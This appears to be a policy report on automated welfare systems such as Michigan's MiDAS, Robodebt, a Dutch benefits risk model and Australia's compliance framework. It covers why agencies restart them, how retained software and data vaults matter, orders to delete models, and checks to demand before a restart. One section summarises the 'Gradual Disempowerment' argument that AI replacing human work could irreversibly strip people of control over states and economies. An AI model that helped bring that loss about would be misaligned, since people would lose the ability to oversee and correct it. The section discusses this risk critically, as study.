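If automation would save between $70 and $650 per case, the agency would automate only if it had kept its old system. This range is $580 wide because restarting is $58 million cheaper than building, spread over 100,000 cases. Legal losses that would arise with either system raise both thresholds equally. If they came to $20 million, the size of Michigan's Bauserman settlement, the agency would restart above $220 and build above $800. Costs that affect only the old system, such as court supervision after a scandal, narrow the range, but they would have to reach $58 million to close it.

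A human review rule can change whether an agency restarts automation, because it reduces the saving. Suppose automation saves $100 a case, which is enough for the agency to restart. If a new law then requires an official to examine every case, at a cost of $60, the saving falls to $40 and restarting is no longer worthwhile. But careful review can also prevent mistakes. If it cut the expected legal losses to $1 million, the threshold for restarting would fall to $30 a case, and the agency would switch the software back on, with officials deciding the cases.

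If the review were instead a quick sign-off costing $2 a case, the saving would still be $98, so the agency would restart automation and the computer would in practice decide most cases again. A review rule discourages a return to automation only if the review takes real work. In the joint statement of October 2026 published by the Antipoverty Centre, Kate Allingham of Economic Justice Australia asked for discretion by people "who take adequate time to understand the person's circumstances", which would cost more than a quick sign-off.

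Caseload matters too, because the cost of restarting or building a system is mostly fixed. This example applies the same invented costs, excluding legal losses, to the real caseload of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF). Before the pause, the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year because people had failed to reconnect. At that rate, it would cancel about 400,000 over five years, so a restart would cost $5 per cancellation and a new system $150. If an officer's check cost $75, an agency would automate only if it still had the old software.

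Cancellations for persistent failures, by contrast, numbered fewer than 450 a year. A restart would cost about $900 per cancellation, far more than an officer's time costs, so automating them would save no money even with the old software in place. Both powers use the same computer system, so the real costs would not separate so cleanly between them.

The example leaves out most of the harm to claimants, which costs an agency money only when people obtain compensation. The Bauserman settlement covered only a small share of the people MiDAS had falsely accused. An agency that counted only its legal losses would restart automation too readily.

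It also treats the cost of restarting as fixed, when old code can become harder to revive. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that Deloitte found volatility in the TCF software was directly affecting how the compliance system operated. Keeping a system ready also costs money every year. If cheaper programming cut the cost of building a new system from $60 million to $10 million, the threshold for building one would drop from $650 to $150 a case, and dismantling the old one would offer much less protection against a return to automation.

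Agencies don't always weigh costs and savings as firms do. A department might have to pay for restarting automation out of its own budget while the treasury keeps the savings, or a minister might want tougher penalties whatever they cost.

### What became of the four systems

All four systems left a good deal behind, but only one clearly went back to its old job.

| System | Main parts kept | Later use | Renewed delegation |
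|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Benefits platform, fraud flags, claim records, supplier | Flagging claims for staff, calculating penalties, holding payments | No automatic fraud findings, but automatic holds on payments |
| Robodebt | Tax data feeds, matching, online review system, legal powers | Income reviews by staff | No sign of it |
| Dutch benefits risk model | Payment system and its data | Other ways of choosing applications for staff to check | No; staff had always decided the selected cases |
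| TCF | Software, provider contracts, legal powers | Suspensions during the pause, then some cancellations again | Very likely, for people who fail to reconnect |

For the TCF restart of October 2026, DEWR, the employment department, repaired the retained software instead of building a new system. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) describes the returning penalties as automated.

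Beyond the code repairs needed for the restart, DEWR has been testing and mapping every process that might affect someone's payment. It has also drawn up a protocol with Services Australia on which agency does what when the law changes, according to Duggan, the department's secretary. These measures took time and money that would not show up in a comparison of software prices, though a newly built system should have needed them too.

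Under the TCF, DEWR kept the software for both kinds of cancellation but has resumed only those for failing to reconnect, so the retained software cannot explain the difference. The legal distinction between "must" and "may" explains it better, and the difference in caseload also fits the pattern.

The two VAT models that the Dutch tax authority restarted give the hypothesis some further support, though they only selected cases for staff.

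One restart among four systems does not establish a 25% restart rate elsewhere. The TCF attracts attention partly because its penalties resumed, while agencies that quietly left an old system switched off attract very little. A bigger problem is that all four agencies kept substantial parts of their systems. Without comparable agencies that dismantled theirs, nobody can tell how many would have automated again even without the retained parts.

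### New uses for old parts

Agencies can also gradually use a retained system or its data for new purposes, which is called *function creep*. This can affect people as seriously as restarting the old function, and it is harder to notice because that function stays off.

Michigan's pandemic holds come closest to a return to automation. Five years after the state stopped using MiDAS to make fraud findings, the platform flagged almost a third of claims, and payments on those claims stopped. But it is unclear when the agency first programmed MiDAS to hold payments. If it did so before 2015, the pandemic holds were an old function used on a much larger scale, and "creep" describes them less well.

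The evidence from Australia is weaker. Payroll data was put to new uses after Robodebt ended, including in employment services, but this growth probably did not depend on anything retained from Robodebt.

Function creep can begin without a policy reversal. Dutch staff were already consulting FSV, the register of fraud suspicions, about payment plans before the tax authority closed it. The rules for the backups then narrowed the permitted uses.

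Measuring function creep properly would require a written purpose for each system and a record of its later uses. Services Australia had not published 19 of its 32 data-matching protocols, so outsiders could not read the original purpose in those 19 or compare it with what the agency does now.

New programmes such as the aged-care tool should be counted separately because they did not revive an old system. Michigan's new benefits platform, MiUI, is a mixed case. If the state ever uses it to re-automate decisions that staff now make, the old claim histories might have helped, but the old code would not have.

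### Cancelled systems elsewhere

A sample larger than these three cases would help show whether retained systems make a return to automation more likely. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and other websites between February and September 2020. They studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

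Not all 61 cases involve a system that an agency could restart. In 18 of them, an authority had banned or suspended a technology in advance, often facial recognition. Another 3 ended during development and 9 after a pilot. Agencies stopped the remaining 31 systems after putting them to use, and these cases most resemble MiDAS and Robodebt. Of all 61 cases, 32 concerned policing and justice, and only 12 concerned fraud detection in welfare and benefits.

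The recorded reasons for stopping overlap, because a single case could have several:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

"Legal action" here includes city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, which account for 9 of the 19 cases, so fewer than a third of the 61 systems faced a lawsuit or formal legal complaint.

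These reasons suggest that restarts are most likely when an agency values a system but has to stop it over a legal fault, because the agency still expects the savings and can restart once it has fixed the fault. The TCF followed this path. An agency that stops a system because it doesn't work has little to gain from restarting it, even if doing so is easy. Half of the 61 cases involved doubts about effectiveness, so keeping the software may be harmless in many of them. This is an inference from the switching-cost model, and Redden and colleagues did not set out to test it.

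Their definition also shows why the word "cancelled" can mislead. They correctly list MiDAS as a system that Michigan stopped using for automated fraud assessments in 2015, but the platform stayed in service until 2026. They also list Robodebt, although matching and income reviews continued. The Dutch example among the 12 case studies is SyRI, a risk-detection system run by the social affairs ministry and separate from the tax authority's systems. A count of cancelled functions can therefore be accurate without showing how many systems the agencies dismantled.

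The sample has other limits. Redden and colleagues acknowledged that it might be incomplete and was meant to capture what the public could readily find. Cancellations that made the news are easier to find than those that didn't, and the same would be true of restarts. The search ended in September 2020, when few of the agencies had had much time to reconsider their cancellations.

The 31 systems stopped after use would still be a good starting point for a test. Researchers could record which parts of each system the agency kept, why it stopped using the system, and whether it had automated the same decision again ten years later. They would have to compare systems stopped for similar reasons, since an agency may be more willing to dismantle a system it already thinks is useless. Otherwise, dismantling would appear to prevent a return to automation in cases where nobody wanted one.

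### Other explanations for a restart

A benefits agency needs a platform whether or not it automates decisions, so the realistic alternative to keeping the whole system is to keep the platform and remove the part that makes decisions.

This weakens the hypothesis considerably. If the invented agency had removed only its decision software, automating again might cost $10 million instead of $60 million, and the threshold would fall from $650 a case to $150. Most of the latent capacity would then lie in the claims platform and the data, which the agency needs. Dismantling the decision software would still make a restart more expensive, but by much less than the price of a new platform.

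Data matching does not lead to automated debts by itself, since Australia used it for years before Robodebt. But it made Robodebt cheaper to build and created the backlog that made the scheme attractive. An agency that ends automated decisions but still produces more flags than its staff can handle may face the same pressure to automate again.

This case shows that the systems and data around a decision can encourage automation even before any decision software exists. Better payroll data could reduce the pressure to automate by leaving fewer discrepancies to clear. The case is not evidence that stopped systems tend to return, because the decision had not been delegated to a computer before.

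Scandal makes a restart less likely, perhaps much less. Robodebt's refunds came to $721 million. Most of that was money the government should never have collected, so refunding it was not a true loss. Even so, a minister who proposed a similar scheme would have to explain why it would not end the same way. There is no sign that Australia has revived income averaging against past benefits, even though it kept the matching and most of its powers. In the example, the political damage from a restart may well outweigh the $58 million that would close the gap.

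Public anger gave less protection against a return to automation in the TCF than in Robodebt. The best-known group of unlawful TCF cancellations included 964 people, while Robodebt led to hundreds of thousands of refunds, and DEWR announced a pause instead of an end. The date error may have caused many more people to lose payments, but that larger number became prominent later.

Law and budgets may matter more than software in many cases. Michigan kept MiDAS for 11 years after its reversal without restoring automatic fraud findings, which a 2016 statute forbade. The TCF restart followed a legal duty to cancel payments, and deleting the code would not have removed that duty.

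Retained software also matters less when the expected savings are large. A government that expects to save billions, as Australia did from automating income reports, is unlikely to be deterred by spending $60 million on a new system. Retained software is more likely to affect the decision when the savings are modest, as they might be for a single penalty or a small state agency. A restart would also be easiest to miss in these cases, because they attract less attention than a national scheme.

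Retained software probably made the TCF restart cheaper and sooner, but the cases provide little evidence that keeping the software determined whether an agency returned to automation.

### Gradual disempowerment and irreversibility

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much bolder argument that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover, simply through AI systems replacing people in one role after another.

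The argument is that people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because economies and states have so far needed their labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour, people lose the leverage it gave them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens.

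Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use the law to protect their economic position. Organisations that insisted on human involvement would lose out to competitors that did not. The loss of influence could eventually become "effectively irreversible", and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

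This is a far stronger claim than hysteresis. In the switching-cost model, an agency can always stop or restart if it is willing to pay, whereas disempowered people could no longer reverse course. The MiDAS and Robodebt reversals show that people can take back control of decisions after automation has harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. They did so through courts, auditors, journalists and elected politicians, which are forms of deliberate control. These channels worked, though slowly, even for unemployed people, who have little economic leverage because they have no work to withhold.

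The reversals do not refute the argument, however, because Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that every small handover is permanent. They distinguish earlier technology, which automated narrow tasks, from AI that could compete with people in nearly all kinds of thinking. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules to one kind of case, and people still ran the agencies, courts and legislatures around them. Michigan's agency also had no competitors. A company that keeps expensive staff can lose customers to a rival, but claimants could not go elsewhere when the agency had people make fraud findings again in 2015.

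One part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument has a small-scale counterpart in these cases. They warn that firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. An agency can return decisions to people only if it still has staff who know how to make them. Michigan's staff reviewed thousands of withdrawn fraud cases within about two months of the August 2015 change, while most of the unfinished Robodebt reviews were still open almost ten months after averaging stopped, partly because of the pandemic. Both reversals would have been harder if the agencies had let their experienced caseworkers go, whatever they did with the software.

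*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, argues that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The four systems show that governments can interrupt the use of a technology, but those governments did not interrupt the technology's progress, and Michigan's replacement for MiDAS should be easier to reprogram than the original. If software becomes cheaper and more capable each year, the invented agency's saving per case will rise and its cost of building will fall. Eventually, even an agency that had dismantled everything would save money by automating, unless the law forbade it or the cost of mistakes also rose.

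## What dismantling would take and how a restart can be controlled

Even when new software is cheap, dismantling an old system can delay a return to automation and prevent staff from accessing old data. Its effect depends on which part the agency removes, whether anyone outside the agency can confirm the removal, and whether the agency could restore that part from a backup.

| Part | What removal means | Can an outsider check? | Can a backup undo it? |
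|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Deleting the code that turns a flag into a finding, including old versions | Only by inspecting the software | Yes |
| Data access | Closing the feed and withdrawing staff permissions | Partly, because the sender can confirm that it has stopped | Only for past records |
| Scores and models | Destroying the model, its scores and the examples it learned from | Only by inspecting the files | Yes |
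| Supplier contract | Ending the contract and recovering the supplier's copies of data | Usually, from public contract records | No, but the supplier may still sell the product |
| Legal power | Repealing the statute | Yes | No, but the legislature can restore it |

Deleting a simple decision rule achieves little. A programmer could rewrite Robodebt's income averaging in an afternoon, so banning its use matters more than erasing the code. The Dutch benefits risk model would be harder to recreate because its weights and thresholds came from years of checked applications.

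Deleting those applications would not have removed what the model had learned from them. *Position* (2026), a paper on companies that train AI with material they had no right to use, explains that the influence of training data is spread throughout a large model, so a company that deletes only the files keeps most of the benefit. The Dutch model was much simpler, but a threshold learned from old cases would also have survived their deletion. An agency that destroys a model but keeps the examples can train another. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses methods for removing the influence of particular records from a model, which in principle would take less computing than retraining it from scratch.

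FSV, the Dutch register of fraud suspicions, was hard to delete. It had no delete function, so the tax authority needed a separate program to remove old entries, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Staff could also export 20,000 to 30,000 entries at a time. The tax authority had no rules on these exports and did not check them afterwards, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023). About 22 exports of 25,000 entries would have copied the whole register. The tax authority later searched its network drives for recognisable copies, and a member of the Tweede Kamer asked what it had found. Even a thorough search could miss a renamed spreadsheet or a copy on a USB stick.

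### Deletion can destroy the evidence victims need

Erasing every copy of FSV would have blocked the regulator's investigation, kept the tax authority from answering people who asked whether they were listed, and prevented the planned use of the register in parents' compensation cases. The authority's head of information security was supposed to review periodically whether the authority still needed the copies.

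In 2020 the Dutch parliament asked the tax authority to stop deleting records, even though some were past their legal retention period. The government agreed to keep emails and shared drives that might show how staff had handled fraud suspicions. It had already halted the destruction of benefit files, but about 9,000 appeal files had been destroyed by then. The government told parliament that it could reconstruct these cases well from scanned letters and from decisions in TVS, the payment system that had fed the risk model. TVS was therefore also a source of evidence for the parents.

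Australia's employment department, DEWR, is using its own records to find the people most likely to qualify for compensation over cancelled payments. If it had deleted those records, it would have had to wait for people to come forward, and many probably don't know that the computer counted the days wrongly. They would also have had to prove their losses from their own papers.

An agency can have conflicting legal duties to keep records and to destroy them. Grinwis and Van Dijk (2026), in *Motie van de leden Grinwis en Inge van Dijk*, asked the Dutch government to identify conflicts between three laws. The archives act requires agencies to transfer documents within ten years and keep them accessible, the open-government act requires them to find and publish information quickly, and the GDPR requires them to destroy personal data they no longer need. The two members of parliament added that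 these conflicts did not excuse giving parliament incomplete information.

### The Dutch data vault as a sealed archive

An agency can try to meet both demands by sealing its old records. Ordinary staff lose access, a few authorised people can open the archive for listed purposes, and the software logs what they do. The Dutch tax authority's data vault had some of these features, and its history shows the risk of leaving out the others.

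The tax authority set up the vault in 2019 because it was badly behind with deleting and archiving files. Software moved old files from shared drives into the vault, selecting them by criteria such as the date of the last change, without anyone reading them. It replaced each file with a small web page where an employee could ask for the file back. The vault logged where each file had come from and every request to return one. The accounting firm BDO (2026), which investigated the vault for the finance ministry, found that the vault did restrict access effectively.

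The sorting that was supposed to follow mostly did not happen. The departments responsible for the files often didn't know enough about the vault's contents to sort them. An internal note published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, described the vault as a temporary solution for data that the tax authority should already have deleted. Seven years later the files were still there. The government put their number at 64 million or more in April 2026 and at about 25 million by July.

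Evidence in the vault also failed to reach a parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy. The tax authority searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, so it missed the web pages that pointed to the vault. Employees asked more than once whether the search included the vault, but BDO found no record of an answer. The government had told parliament about the vault twice in 2019. It found no sign that anyone had left the vault out on purpose, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026).

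In May 2020, the day after someone filed a criminal complaint against the tax authority, staff created a second sealed collection to preserve evidence for prosecutors. They copied the mailboxes and network drives of 1,020 employees who had worked on benefits. BDO found no sign that anyone had done anything with the copies since, and the inquiry did not receive material from them either.

People who asked about their own data also got incomplete answers. This led the Raad van State to rule in September 2026 that the minister had to search the vault. In August 2026 a lawyer for hundreds of affected parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint accusing officials of withholding or misappropriating evidence, according to Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026).

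The government now plans to make the vault searchable, hand over what parliament should have received, archive or destroy the rest, and then dismantle the vault completely. It promised in Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026) to log every search and keep an untouched backup, but gave no date for destroying the backup. It also postponed final decisions on people's information requests until it knows what the vault contains. This avoids more wrong answers, but some people have been waiting since 2021. On 4 December 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (2026) announced a first release of documents about the vault.

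A better archive would have had an index from the start, a clear owner and a date for deciding what to destroy, and staff would have had to include it in every search for personal data. Indexing need not take long. After a trial on 200,000 files, the tax authority expected to index all the files it could readily open in about four weeks. But an index also makes a restart easier, because a searchable collection of old fraud suspicions could serve as a new register. Limits on who may search the archive, and for what purpose, therefore matter more once it is indexed.

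### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against businesses, has ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement* because the company has to give up what it gained from the data.

Earlier orders often covered the data but not the algorithms trained on it. In a case about children's privacy, the FTC let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on the disputed data, according to Weil (2021). But in 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information the firm had collected without proper notice and consent, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain.

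The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, gave it 90 days to delete any model developed even partly from illegally collected user data. Everalbum confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. Mintz (2024) takes this as proof that such orders lead to algorithms being destroyed, but the confirmation came from the company itself. In a 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, the FTC required a sworn statement under penalty of perjury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). A sworn statement makes lying riskier, but it is a weaker check than having an inspector look for copies.

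In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete improperly collected biometric data and dismantle the AI tools it had built with that data, according to Locke Lord (2024). The case also concerned how the company had used facial recognition. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal analysis, distinguishes orders based on tainted data from those based on harmful use. An order based on tainted data would fit FSV, because the Dutch regulator objected to the data it held. Only an order based on harmful use would clearly cover MiDAS, where the problem was mostly unjustified conclusions drawn from wage records that Michigan was entitled to hold.

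All of these FTC orders bound private companies. It is unclear whether any authority has ordered a government to destroy a model used to administer public benefits. European data protection regulators can order public bodies to erase personal data or stop processing them, but a ban on using a system does not necessarily require its destruction.

Destroying a benefits model would cause the same problem as deleting case files, because people the model had selected might never find out why. The agency could give a sealed copy to a regulator or court before deleting its own. The regulator would need enough technical skill to run the model, and the agency would need to hand over the data that went into it.

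### What to require before a restart

An agency that keeps its platform could still have to meet certain conditions before the system decides cases again.

New legal approval should cover both the current law and what the software does. DEWR's lawyers and policy staff had each relied on the other to understand the automatic cancellations, so a lawyer who read only the policy could approve the same mistake again. Approval also takes time, about a year for those cancellations. An agency might choose lawyers likely to agree with it, which is a reason to give an outside body the final say.

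Published test results would let outsiders check the agency's assurances. DEWR has published useful journey maps of how the resumed suspensions and cancellations are meant to work for job seekers, but test results would show what the software actually did. For example, DEWR could publish what happens when Leila contacts her provider on the last permitted day. Such tests should be based on the statute, because the unlawful cancellations would have passed a test based on the agency's own rules. Publishing the details of fraud filter tests could help impostors, so an auditor might have to review those results in private.

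The agency should also test whether a stop works in the running software. Such a test would probably have caught the TCF's 45 cancellations after the pause. On the first day of a pause, staff could enter invented cases that would have led to a cancellation the day before, and check that the payments continue. They could also count real cancellations under the paused power every day, since even one would indicate a fault. These checks take little effort, but staff would have to repeat the test after every software update, and it covers only the function they think to check. A successful test of the stop on MiDAS's fraud findings, for example, would not have shown whether its payment holds had stopped.

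Data-sharing agreements could expire after, say, three years unless the agencies renew them and publish their current purpose. However, renewal may become a formality, and an agreement that lapses by accident could delay payments or let overpayments build up. Agencies could limit the damage from a lapse by setting separate expiry dates for using the data to pay benefits and for using them to pursue debts.

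Keeping enough trained staff to decide every case without the system is probably the most expensive of these controls. For TCF cancellations, it would take roughly 50 full-time officers. The department could preserve some skill in deciding cases by having officers decide a random 1% without seeing the computer's result. At an hour per case, that would take about 800 hours a year, or half a full-time job. But so few officers could not take over all the decisions if the software had to stop overnight.

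These controls make a restart harder, but if they applied only to old systems, an agency could avoid them by buying a new one. A legislature could prevent this by applying the controls to any decision of a given kind, such as cancelling a payment, whichever software makes it.

### Signs that an outsider could track

An auditor or parliamentary committee could ask an agency how long it would need between an order to restart and the first automated decision. The TCF's 25 months are a poor guide to a future restart, because DEWR has already corrected the dates and rewritten the notices. A short restart time may only mean that the agency maintains its software well. It would be more worrying if the time kept falling while the agency said it had no plans to restart, especially if it was also paying a supplier to keep the decision software ready.

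The share of findings that reviewers overturn is another useful sign. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a high overturn rate for decisions by Australian employment providers, and recommended that DEWR use this data to target its checks and tell providers about their mistakes. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the findings may be mostly correct or the reviewers may be approving them without much thought. If reviewers overturn 2% of a computer's findings, a second team could recheck a random sample without seeing the first result. If the second team overturned 20%, the original reviewers would probably be deferring to the computer.

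Outsiders could also compare successive versions of a data-matching protocol to see when an agency starts using an old feed for something new. In Australia, a change from prompting people to check their payroll figures to raising debts from those figures would be a clear warning. So would a change from helping job seekers claim activity points to penalising them for unreported work. But this depends on agencies publishing their protocols and keeping them up to date, and Services Australia had left most of its protocols unpublished. Staff can also begin using the data differently without any change to the protocol. An auditor could detect that from the access logs, if allowed to see them.
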